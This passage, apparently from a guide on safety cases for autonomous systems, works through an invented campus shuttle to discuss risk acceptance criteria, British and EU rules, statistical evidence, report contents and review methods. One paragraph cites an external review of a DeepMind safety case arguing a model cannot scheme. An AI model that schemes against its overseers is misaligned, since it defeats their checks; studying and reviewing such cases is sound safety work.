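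If the campus shuttle runs for 3,000 hours a year, the indicative figure allows 0.0003 deaths a year. The shuttle's estimated risk is 0.001 deaths a year, more than three times that limit. However, the company could argue that the comparable service is the old minibus, at 0.002 deaths a year.

The regulation leaves room for that argument. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's guidance, stresses that 10⁻⁷ is only an example. It pairs shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis and automated freight between hubs with trucks, and leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify the comparison. The manufacturer therefore has an incentive to choose a dangerous service as the comparison, and the approval authority needs enough local accident data to notice if it does.

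The choice of unit also affects how strict a limit is. One death in 10 million hours is one in 200 million miles for a city taxi averaging 20 miles per hour, but one in 400 million miles for a vehicle averaging 40. A limit per hour therefore allows the taxi twice as many deaths per mile. Ciuffo and colleagues also allow rates per kilometre or per trip.

They give several reasons for a manufacturer to set a stricter figure. Aggregate accident data mix careful drivers with everyone else, and drivers in fatal crashes are not typical of careful drivers. People may also tolerate crashes by automated vehicles less than crashes by human drivers. They suggest manufacturers could tighten their criteria over time.

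### How many miles would prove it

If a vehicle causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving m miles without causing one is e^(−rm). That chance falls to 5% when rm is about 3. A company that has driven 3/r miles without a death can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. The same rule gave the limit of 3 in 2,000 for the shuttle's track trials.

Human driving in the United States results in a little more than one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is below one per 100 million miles, its operator needs about 300 million miles without a death. If the operator decides in advance to allow one death, it needs about 474 million miles.

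Even a vehicle that is safer than the benchmark can easily fail this test. One that is twice as safe would still cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 300 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of causing none. One that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle is dangerous.

To meet the European figure, the operator would need 30 million hours without a death. Outside automated parking, the EU's small-series scheme lets a manufacturer register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year. If each ran for 3,000 hours a year, the first 1,500 would take nearly seven years to accumulate those hours. Manufacturers can't have that evidence before the vehicles go into service, so they have to supplement road evidence with simulation, replays of recorded drives and arguments that two independent failures would have to coincide.

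Operators do have evidence on less severe crashes. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on British safety standards, cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025, Waymo's fleet had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. It also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

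These reductions are too large and consistent to dismiss as luck. Waymo supplied the data for both studies, but the studies used different kinds of records, insurance claims and crash reports, and their results agree. This is good evidence that Waymo's fleet injured far fewer people where it operated than average human drivers would have.

The data from 56.7 million miles show much less about deaths than about injuries. A fleet that averaged one death per 100 million miles would have a 57% chance of driving that far without one. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would only have shown that the rate was below about 5 per 100 million miles. A drop in injuries also doesn't guarantee an equal drop in deaths, because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds. Fleets have driven much further since January 2025, so the evidence on deaths is improving.

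Driving more miles will not solve every problem. The total combines miles from successive software versions, and the latest version may have driven only a small part of it. Results from wide American streets may not hold on narrow British ones, and a regulator can learn very little about a competitor's vehicle from one company's record. Waymo's own release criteria include many measures besides crash rates.

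### Britain's careful and competent driver

Most of these comparisons are with the average driver. In Britain, the argument has been about whether that is the right driver to choose. In their review of the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
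- overall, safer than the average human driver.

Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes per billion miles, and would have only 60 if none of them drank, sped or looked at a phone. An automated vehicle with a rate of 80 is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful and competent one. Under the remaining option, read literally, the vehicle would fail as soon as it was at fault for a single crash.

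Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In their 2022 report, the Commissions left the choice to ministers and recommended that the law require ministers to publish a standard. The government of the day then proposed that self-driving vehicles should match competent and careful drivers. Of those who responded to this proposal, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

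The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 partly settles how much risk is acceptable from self-driving vehicles in Britain. It requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. Ministers may set a standard higher than careful and competent. The Secretary of State must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely.

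The government asked for evidence on that choice in 2025 and received 80 responses. According to the Department for Transport's summary, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), critics argued that a human benchmark was unambitious because the public holds railways and airlines to stricter standards than drivers. Several thought "absence of unreasonable risk" was too vague to apply. Others doubted that anyone had a practical method for comparing vehicles with human drivers before deployment. They preferred to examine design, testing and engineering practice first and make the comparison once there was enough data.

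Industry respondents replied that a higher standard was undefined and impossible to measure. It would also go beyond the new UN regulation on automated driving (number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs), which uses the level of a competent and careful driver. In six public workshops that the Department commissioned, participants gave the careful and competent standard moderate support, and liked it better once they understood that it was higher than average. A survey by DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support for the vehicles.

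In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft statement that sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The Department argues that a higher standard would delay vehicles that might save lives. That is reasonable if the delay would be long and the vehicles are much safer than average. But some developers may already have passed this standard, in which case it will put little pressure on them to improve.

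The draft contains ten principles. Vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. They should improve road safety for everyone and interact safely with other road users, especially vulnerable ones, and with the emergency services. They should drive themselves only within the limits of their design. Under the last principle, the design should suit the territory, and any comparison with human drivers should use data that represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's American results would not meet that requirement as they stand.

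None of the ten principles includes a crash rate. Some respondents had asked for one, such as a fixed percentage below that of human drivers. The Department replied that British trials were too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Police collision data are also unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics arrive too late for a decision on authorisation.

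Instead, the Secretary of State would look at how the vehicle behaves. Driving examiners already judge people this way, and Britain's driver and vehicle agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding version, in which the benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

The Department infers that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This inference is weaker for a machine than for a person. An examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can assume that the person would also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, but can't assume the same of a vehicle that drives equally well. The safety case therefore needs evidence about rare perception failures as well as good behaviour in tests.

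The principles are proposals until ministers adopt a final statement.

### Who bears the remaining risk

An automated system can reduce average risk while increasing the risk to some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians over some period, and automated vehicles covering the same distance would kill 20 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 65, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. The vehicles would pass GAMAB and positive risk balance, which compare totals. They would fail MEM or the upper limit of ALARP only if some individual's risk rose above the limit.

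Pedestrians have a particular reason to object, because they bear extra risk and may get nothing in return, while passengers chose the vehicle and benefit from the ride. The British draft therefore says that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, but the draft does not specify how much. The European Commission's 2022 regulation addresses one version of this problem by forbidding manufacturers to prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it.

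Waymo's figures suggest that its fleet has not shifted risk from occupants to pedestrians, since injury crashes fell sharply for both. But the risk could still have risen for some pedestrians. Suppose human drivers would have injured 200 pedestrians, one of them in a wheelchair, and the automated fleet injured 16, three of them in wheelchairs. Pedestrian injuries would have fallen by 92% while injuries to wheelchair users tripled. With numbers this small, the increase could be due to chance, and it would take years to collect enough crash data to tell. An operator would therefore have to test detection of wheelchair users separately.

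Consultations may also miss such cases. The 80 responses in 2025 included 11 from safety and road user groups but none from a disability group.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but sets no numerical limit. Under Article 9(5), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, as well as the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The British military's grid lacks this check on combined risk.

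Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, or by what standard. In practice the provider will usually decide, since the company that sells the product must run the risk management system. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP because it makes no allowance for cost. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

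These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities' preparations running late. According to DLA Piper, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

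Road vehicles and aircraft are largely outside this timetable because the Act leaves them to their own legislation, though the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. A company that sells an AI system to control traffic lights could therefore fall under Article 9, while a maker of driverless taxis would answer to the vehicle regulation. The traffic-light company will have to test its system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has already defined, so it must decide how much risk is acceptable before it sees the results.

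## What must the documents show the person deciding?

The person who judges whether a system meets the company's acceptance criterion will not read the whole safety case. A vehicle's safety case can contain thousands of items, including hazard analyses, test logs, training records and meeting minutes. Duty holders and regulators mostly read the safety case report, so anything missing from it probably won't affect their decision.

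### The case and the report

The size of the full case depends on the system's risk and complexity. The UK Ministry of Defence expects anything from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive documentation behind a nuclear licence. Under its procedure, the person who approves the report needs a concise account of why the system is safe and how strong the argument is. A regulator needs far more technical detail, with references to the underlying documents.

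HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes a similar division for low-speed automated vehicles, which would include the campus shuttle. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering consultancy, led the work for the Department for Transport with partners including the University of York. Companies would submit reports and keep the full cases, because regulators might find it impractical to scrutinise everything. The regulator could still demand any part of a full case, and would agree with the company at an early stage how much detail to expect. A shuttle in its own lane with a member of staff on board might need less analysis than one that mixes with city traffic.

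The people who write the report usually want the reader to accept the safety case. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, which draws on their firm's work with vehicle developers, Wagner and Carlan (2024) write that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk". They add that teams within many companies disagree about the risk.

A partial remedy is to make the summary easy to check. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the top document to make sense on its own and to link clearly to everything beneath it (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). A reader can test this by picking a number and tracing it to its source. If the shuttle's report gives 2,000 successful detection trials, the reader should be able to reach the trial log in a few steps and see how tall the dummies were.

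### What belongs in the report

The table shows what a person deciding on the shuttle would need, with invented entries.

| Content | Entry for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Carry passengers on the campus loop for 12 months from 1 March |
| Exact system and operating conditions | Software version 4.2, on the loop, in daylight and no more than light rain |
| Acceptance criterion and its justification | Risk no higher than the minibus, because the shuttle replaces it |
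| Significant residual risks, each with an owner | A child steps out from between parked cars (head of operations) |
| Assumptions | The university keeps the hedges at the main crossing below one metre |
| Weakest evidence | Detection trials used dummies on a track |
| Known counter-evidence | The brakes acted late in 3 of 60 test runs |
| Conditions of use | No more than 10 km/h beside parked cars |
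| Events that end its validity | Any change to the detection software |

A vague request makes it hard to know what a signature allows. Someone could later read "Note the safety status of the shuttle" as permission to carry passengers in winter. The request in the table includes a place, a purpose and an end date.

The documents need to describe the operating conditions with similar precision. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for. HORIBA MIRA wants the company to define the target operating domain too, which is the actual place where the vehicle will run. The shuttle's ODD might be "paved campus roads", but its target operating domain is this loop, with 25 parking bays and a crossing outside the lecture halls. The operator would have to compare the two and correct, mitigate or justify any mismatch. Under this proposal, a company that had tested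 only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes.

The description of a domain can also be too coarse. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area. If its developers list only "people" as a feature of the domain, they may miss differences between adults and children that affect safety. Listing only "doors" for an office robot creates the same problem, because laser sensors may not detect translucent ones.

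The company needs to justify its acceptance criterion because it can choose one that makes its system look good. A duty holder who sees only the comparison with the minibus would not learn that the shuttle fails the limit on individual risk because of the attendant. The report should therefore also give the results for any other commonly used criterion that the system fails.

Every significant residual risk needs an owner who can act on it. *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020) requires a safety case for British vehicle trials to name the organisation that developed it and the one that owns it. Naming these organisations is a minimum, because each risk also needs an individual owner. The report should also give the combined risk.

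Assumptions often concern other organisations. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium that writes guidance for the vehicle industry, points out that a vehicle depends on roads, traffic signals and passengers as well as its own design. Different organisations look after these, and each makes assumptions about the others' work. No organisation is responsible for checking that the assumptions are consistent, so MISRA recommends that each write down its significant ones. The shuttle company should also record who confirmed each assumption. If nobody has told the university's gardeners that the hedge must be kept to one metre, they may let it grow when they are busy.

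The documents should present the weakest evidence near the front. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants potential weaknesses identified clearly, for instance in the summary or main conclusions, along with what the company has done or could do about them. It also warns against undue pessimism. Suppose the shuttle's engineers multiply one uncertain risk by ten to be cautious and leave the others unchanged. That risk will look like the largest, and the duty holder may spend money on it that would have saved more people elsewhere.

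The documents should include counter-evidence, which is anything that suggests a claim is false. Test staff can miss it if they record only collisions. HORIBA MIRA recommends that they also record harmless failures, such as a vehicle not detecting a pedestrian who happens to stay on the pavement. The documents should also include rejected advice. In British defence projects, a project leader who overrules an independent specialist has to justify the decision in writing.

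A report also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner. Wagner and Carlan propose attaching safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold which, if crossed, means the claim may be false. For the claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians in time, the company might count hard braking events per 1,000 km. The duty holder could then make acceptance conditional on the count staying below an agreed figure.

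Wagner and Carlan also favour "live" safety cases, with links that always lead to the latest evidence. This is useful for engineers but awkward for the person who signs, because the evidence could change after they sign. The duty holder should sign a frozen copy and hear about any later change that matters.

### One risk, written two ways

Take the child who steps out from between parked cars. A poor entry in the report might read:

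> Pedestrian emerges from behind parked vehicle. Mitigation: reduced speed, emergency braking. Likelihood: low. Severity: moderate. Residual risk: ALARP. Owner: safety team. Status: closed.

All of that could be true, but the duty holder cannot tell how often the company expects a collision, how it knows, or what else it could have done. The invented entry below is more useful.

| Field | Entry |
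|---|---|
| Scenario | The shuttle passes the parking bays, a child steps out less than 2.7 m ahead, and the shuttle has chosen to travel at 10 km/h |
| Harm | Impact at about 7 km/h if the child is 2 m ahead, and at 10 km/h if the child is closer than 1.4 m |
| Frequency | About one collision with a pedestrian in 10 years, but possibly one in 4 or 5 |
| Contribution to total risk | 0.0005 deaths a year, half the estimate for the whole shuttle |
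| Evidence | In 200 hours, observers saw four people step out along the 150 m of bays |
| Assumptions | People step out in front of the shuttle as often as at other times, and one collision in 200 is fatal |
| Weakest evidence | The fatality figure is an engineer's estimate based on injuries to adults |
| Counter-evidence | In 3 of 60 track runs the brakes acted after 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5, for unknown reasons |
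| Options not taken | Slow to 5 km/h, adding 54 seconds a lap, or close the bays, at £15,000 a year |
| Owner | Head of operations, who can change the speed limit |
| Reopen if | The braking software or the parking layout changes, or a nursery opens on campus |

The scenario describes what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend. Including the decision reminds the reader that the company could change that decision.

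The reader can also check the frequency:

- People stepping out per hour: 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02
- Time to pass the bays at 10 km/h: 54 seconds, or 0.015 hours
- Fraction of the 150 m that is too close for the shuttle to stop: 2.7 ÷ 150 = 0.018
- Expected collisions per pass: 0.02 × 0.015 × 0.018 = 5.4 in a million
- Expected collisions in 18,000 passes a year: about 0.1

Four sightings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the upper 95% confidence limit, the rate would be about 2.3 times as high, and the shuttle would cause 0.0011 deaths a year in this one scenario. That is more than the 0.001 the company estimated for all its risks together. The late braking could increase the risk further, since a delay of 0.8 seconds lengthens the stopping distance from 2.7 to 3.5 metres.

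The options matter most to the decision. At 5 km/h the shuttle could stop in about a metre, but it would take twice as long to pass the bays, so the number of collisions would fall by only about a quarter. The remaining collisions would be less severe because no impact would exceed 5 km/h. The lower speed would add less than a minute to each lap, so the head of operations would find it hard to reject.

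Closing the bays would remove the risk and cost £150,000 over ten years. At the estimated rate, closure would halve the shuttle's total risk, and ALARP would require the company to spend at most £100,000 on that reduction, so it need not close them. At the higher rate, the limit rises to about £220,000, and the company ought to close them. The head of operations might therefore pay for another few hundred hours of observation before deciding. Given only the poor entry, they would have signed for 10 km/h straight away.

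The Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly expects a safety case to record all the options considered for reducing risk and to justify the choice among them. This much detail would be excessive for a small risk. The shuttle company could record and justify its options in full for the few risks that make up most of the total, and leave the rest in the hazard log.

### The argument that SACE supplies

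Even if each risk on a list is well described, the list may be incomplete, or the vehicle may not behave as the entries assume. The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues sets out an argument that covers both points. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

The top claim is that the autonomous system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The argument then splits into operation inside and outside the defined operating context, as the shuttle's outline did. That context is the domain the system operates in, the tasks it performs autonomously and the scenarios it may meet.

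For operation inside the context, the developers argue that they have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario. They first write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave. The shuttle's would include the speed limit beside parked cars. They must then show that the design satisfies the concept. At each level, from the whole vehicle down to its parts, they give evidence that the design meets each safety requirement, or break the requirement down further. They must also show that the design has not introduced failures that nobody has dealt with. For example, a second camera might reduce missed detections but cause the shuttle to freeze when the two cameras give conflicting results.

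A system can leave its context deliberately, as when an employee drives the shuttle back to its depot, or by accident, as when fog arrives halfway round the loop. It must remain sufficiently safe in both cases. The developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary of its context, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy for minimising risk while it is outside. The fog detector meets only the first of these requirements, because the shuttle could detect fog and still put people at risk by stopping in the middle of a junction.

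Small black squares on the SACE diagrams mark where developers must argue separately for confidence in part of the safety case, such as the operating context, the list of hazardous scenarios or the safe operating concept. Developers can mitigate every scenario on their list even if it omits half the hazardous scenarios, so they must also argue that the list is good enough.

That argument can never be complete for a busy street, because there are too many possible scenarios to specify. Nobody will have thought of some scenarios that lie inside the permitted domain. Hawkins and colleagues recommend review by a range of experienced people, simulations that help reviewers picture each scenario, and checks against data from systems already in use. A duty holder with only an hour for questions could usefully spend most of it on the black squares. They might ask who compiled the shuttle's list and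 how many events during the shuttle's trial runs were not on that list.

### What SACE leaves to the decision maker

SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. Its top-level diagram has a place for an argument that the definition is acceptable, but no pattern for that argument. Hawkins and colleagues treat the definition as a separate research question that raises difficult ethical and legal issues. This is a reasonable limit for engineering guidance, but a company could complete all eight stages using a definition that pedestrians on the campus would reject. The duty holder therefore has to settle on the definition before relying on the argument.

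SACE also covers only the work done before deployment, although its top claim extends to the system's whole operational life. A duty holder who accepts that claim needs more evidence than the SACE process produces. They have to know who will recalibrate the shuttle's sensors after a windscreen replacement, how many people will staff the control room, and who can take the vehicles out of service. SACE does not address the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together. If the company ran five shuttles that negotiated with each other over which should go first, it would need a further argument about the fleet.

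### Three other guides

HORIBA MIRA's proposals cover much of what happens after deployment. The manufacturer would submit a report on the vehicle and the operator would submit one on the service, though one company could write both.

The objectives for the vehicle resemble the stages of SACE, with a separate set for machine learning. One of the machine learning objectives requires developers to verify a model with data generated independently of the data used to create and tune it. The operator's objectives are more practical, such as ensuring that staff can undo a software update and that emergency services can disable a vehicle at the scene of an accident. The operator must also arrange for road authorities to give notice of changes to the route.

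HORIBA MIRA did not settle whether the results of scenario tests should go in the manufacturer's report or the operator's. The tests concern the vehicle, but many have to reflect the actual route. If the manufacturer and operator don't agree on this at the start, each could leave the route-specific tests to the other.

The American standard UL 4600 is more useful for finding omissions. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), contains long lists of prompts for topics that a safety case might need to address. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision and the infrastructure and support services on which safety depends, so the shuttle's radio link would be in scope. UL wrote the first edition as criteria for assessing a safety case. It required some specific items, such as a hazard log, but did not mandate an overall design process. In the third edition,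 UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to the lists.

Conformance with UL 4600 therefore doesn't show that a system is acceptably safe. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes the standard, states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's principal contributors, says that an independent assessor must check the safety case, mainly for completeness and traceability, but can work for the developer. The assessor's report gives the degree of conformance, not the contents of the case. A duty holder who receives only that report would know that the company had considered pedestrians between parked cars, but not how many collisions with them it expected.

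SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) comes from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body. The objectives apply to any kind of autonomous system, including drones and ships, and do not depend on a particular way of arguing. To keep them this general, the working group sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and expects users to explain and justify their interpretations. The person deciding should focus on those explanations. If the shuttle company has interpreted "suitable" test data as data from adults only, the duty holder has found a problem, because the data leave out children.

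SASWG concentrates on autonomy and machine learning. It leaves general safety engineering to other standards and does not cover staff competence or the details of certification, but it expects the objectives to inform discussions with regulators.

The shuttle company could use SACE to build its argument, HORIBA MIRA's objectives to plan the service, and UL 4600 to look for gaps, but none of these specifies how much risk to accept. HORIBA MIRA comes closest to discussing this. It recommends that companies argue for an acceptable level of risk case by case, and leaves policymakers to judge whether the statistical confidence is high enough.

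### Complete or readable

A complete safety argument is hard to read. In prose, ambiguity and cross-references interrupt the reader, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing safety arguments automatically. Diagrams avoid some of this, but they become large and complicated for complex systems, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024). It adds that companies typically use free text, which is more flexible and doesn't require them to learn a notation.

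People who work with diagrams mostly like them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports on 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had used a structured notation such as GSN. Many said it helped them organise information, but four had negative opinions. One complained that notations add unnecessary material to an argument that should consist of premises and reasoning. In earlier interviews, reported in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), seven participants said that a clear structure helped developers communicate with safety assessors. Four found the diagrams easy to understand, including an assessor who said they were easy "from a high level".

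The interviews collected opinions from people who already knew the subject. They did not test whether a reader could find a missing hazard or explain why a conclusion followed, both of which a duty holder has to do. A diagram that seems easy to follow may even make a reader less likely to look for what it omits.

The shuttle company could test its draft report by asking a manager who did not work on it to identify the largest residual risk, the weakest evidence behind it, and the events that should stop the service. If the manager gets these wrong, the company should rewrite the report before the duty holder sees it. The company could also remove one important hazard from a practice copy and see whether anyone notices.

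## How does a reviewer test a safety case?

The duty holder learns from a clear report what the shuttle company believes about its risks. A reviewer has to find out whether the company is right, usually in far less time than the report's authors had. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the work between developers and assessors. Developers build a safe system and give true and compelling reasons for believing it is safe. Assessors review those reasons without repeating the developers' work, though they may commission analyses of their own.

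Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a strict method for building and challenging a safety case. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes a more procedural method for regulators, CAP 1801. In 2026 a team used Assurance 2.0 to review a safety case for a Google DeepMind AI model and described the review in detail.

### Settle the question before reading the answer

A reviewer starts by establishing which decision the safety case has to support. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommend obtaining a description of that decision, the system, its surroundings and the period for which the case should hold. The shuttle company wants to carry passengers for 12 months with software version 4.2. If it ran half its track trials with version 4.1, the reviewer should ask whether those results apply to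 version 4.2 before reading the argument.

The reviewer next checks the acceptance criterion. Under the CAA's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019, revised 2021), assessors decide whether they agree with the company's justification for its criterion, rather than choosing one themselves. If the company compares its new system with an old one, they consider whether the old one ran for long enough to provide a baseline. The shuttle's criterion fails this check as it stands, because 0.002 deaths a year is one death in 500 years, and no campus minibus has run for that long. The company must have taken the figure from a larger group of minibuses, and the reviewer needs to know which.

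The reviewer should list the hazards independently before reading the company's hazard log. Barrett and colleagues recommend this because people who have read the developer's analysis tend to think along the same lines. A reviewer could walk the vehicle's loop for an afternoon and note hazards such as students on electric scooters, a delivery lorry that hides the crossing, and a passenger's coat catching in the door.

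Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the company lists 40 hazards, the reviewer lists 20, and 16 appear on both. The reviewer has found 16 of the company's 40, or 40%. If the reviewer also found 40% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 44, so about six are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because both parties will have found the obvious hazards.

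### Test each inference

Most safety arguments are inductive, but Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the claims beneath it are true. In their view, a step that only suggests its conclusion leaves a gap that may hide a safety flaw.

The assumptions behind each step of the argument go into a side-claim. The shuttle company argues that the shuttle is safe because it has dealt with each hazard in its log. That follows only if the log contains every hazard and the company has considered the hazards in combination as well as individually.

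Writing down the side-claim shows the reviewer where the uncertainty lies, as the black squares do on the SACE diagrams, but it does not make the conclusion more certain.

The CAA gives assessors a long list of faults to look for in an inference. One is assuming that a system has a property because all of its components have it. The shuttle's camera may detect pedestrians reliably and its brakes may work well, but the shuttle will still stop too late if its computer takes a second to apply the brakes after the camera detects someone. Other faults include treating a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it and assuming that a company has achieved something because it spent a lot of money trying.

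### Weigh the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement from what it is supposed to show. If the shuttle detected the dummy in all 2,000 trials, the company still has to justify inferring from that result the useful claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians on the campus.

Their example comes from the Second World War. American aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour on the engines rather than the fuselage, because the figures left out the aircraft that did not return, and he reasoned that planes with heavy engine damage had crashed. Similarly, a reviewer of the shuttle should ask whether the 2,000 trials include the ones that staff abandoned halfway through.

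To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, a reviewer can compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The measure that Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, is the logarithm of this ratio:

Weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Take the claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians of every height. The track trials used adult-sized dummies, so a shuttle that overlooks small children could still have a perfect record. The reviewer might reason as follows, using invented probabilities:

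- Before seeing any evidence, the claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1.
- A perfect record with adult dummies has a 95% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The ratio is 1.19, which raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 54%.
- A perfect record in 200 trials with child-sized dummies has a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The ratio is 9, which raises the probability to 91%.

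The 200 new trials are far more valuable evidence than the original 2,000, and another 2,000 with the adult dummies would add almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude more generally that the best additional evidence is a result that someone who had seen the first results would still find surprising if the claim were false.

A record of failure-free operation is also stronger evidence when there are other reasons to trust the system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if nothing else is known, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. If the assessor is already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same record supports a prediction about ten times as long. Airliners depend on this prior confidence because their critical failures must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and one aircraft would need around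 115,000 years to demonstrate that by testing alone. The reviewer therefore has to check what evidence supports the 95%, because an engineer's general optimism would not justify it.

### Look for defeaters, then argue the other side

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle driving towards a wheelchair user without slowing. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim that may still be true. If the test staff dressed every dummy in a reflective jacket, the shuttle might still detect people in dark coats, but the trials would be weak evidence that it does.

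Reviewers could express confidence in a safety case as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, a proposal that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes. A score of 18|20 means that 18 of 20 defeaters are resolved. Confidence should rise as people resolve more of them, but nobody has defined by how much. The score also treats all defeaters as equal. A company that answered 18 small objections and left the late braking unexplained would score 18|20, although the late braking could matter more than all the others combined. In a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield (2024) values the coverage, significance and diversity of defeaters more than their number.

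Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers may end their review once they are confident that the evidence and reasoning are so compelling, and that people have considered the credible objections so thoroughly, that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call this standard indefeasibility. Some doubts can remain, but reviewers must have identified them.

This is more useful than an instruction to be thorough, because it connects the search to the decision. A doubt about whether the shuttle's horn is loud enough for a noisy building site can wait if the loop doesn't pass one. But reviewers can only judge the doubts they have thought of, so a team with little imagination will reach the stopping point sooner than a good one.

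A reviewer can find more doubts by writing a counter-case, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion. A counter-case has to connect objections to evidence and to a conclusion, whereas a list leaves the reader to work out whether they matter. A counter-case for the shuttle might claim that the company has not shown that the service is safe for children. The adult dummies, the fatality estimate based on injuries to adults and the plans for a nursery on the campus would all support this claim. Each could look minor in a separate part of the company's report.

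### Turn doubts into risks

A doubt about a safety argument is different from a risk of harm. For example, the company's dummies may not resemble children. That is a weakness in its reasoning, but it would hurt nobody if the shuttle detected children perfectly well. The risk is that the shuttle may hit a child, an injury with a likelihood and a severity. A duty holder can accept a risk, but has no basis for accepting a doubt until somebody has worked out what would follow if the doubt were justified.

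*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults. The designers have good reasons to think two is enough, but more could occur. The reviewer can ask how likely a third fault is and what its consequence would be, and the product of the two is a risk.

The doubt about children can be treated in the same way. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the shuttle fails to detect one small child in 50:

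- Small children who cross in front of the shuttle: 20 a day for 300 days, or 6,000 a year
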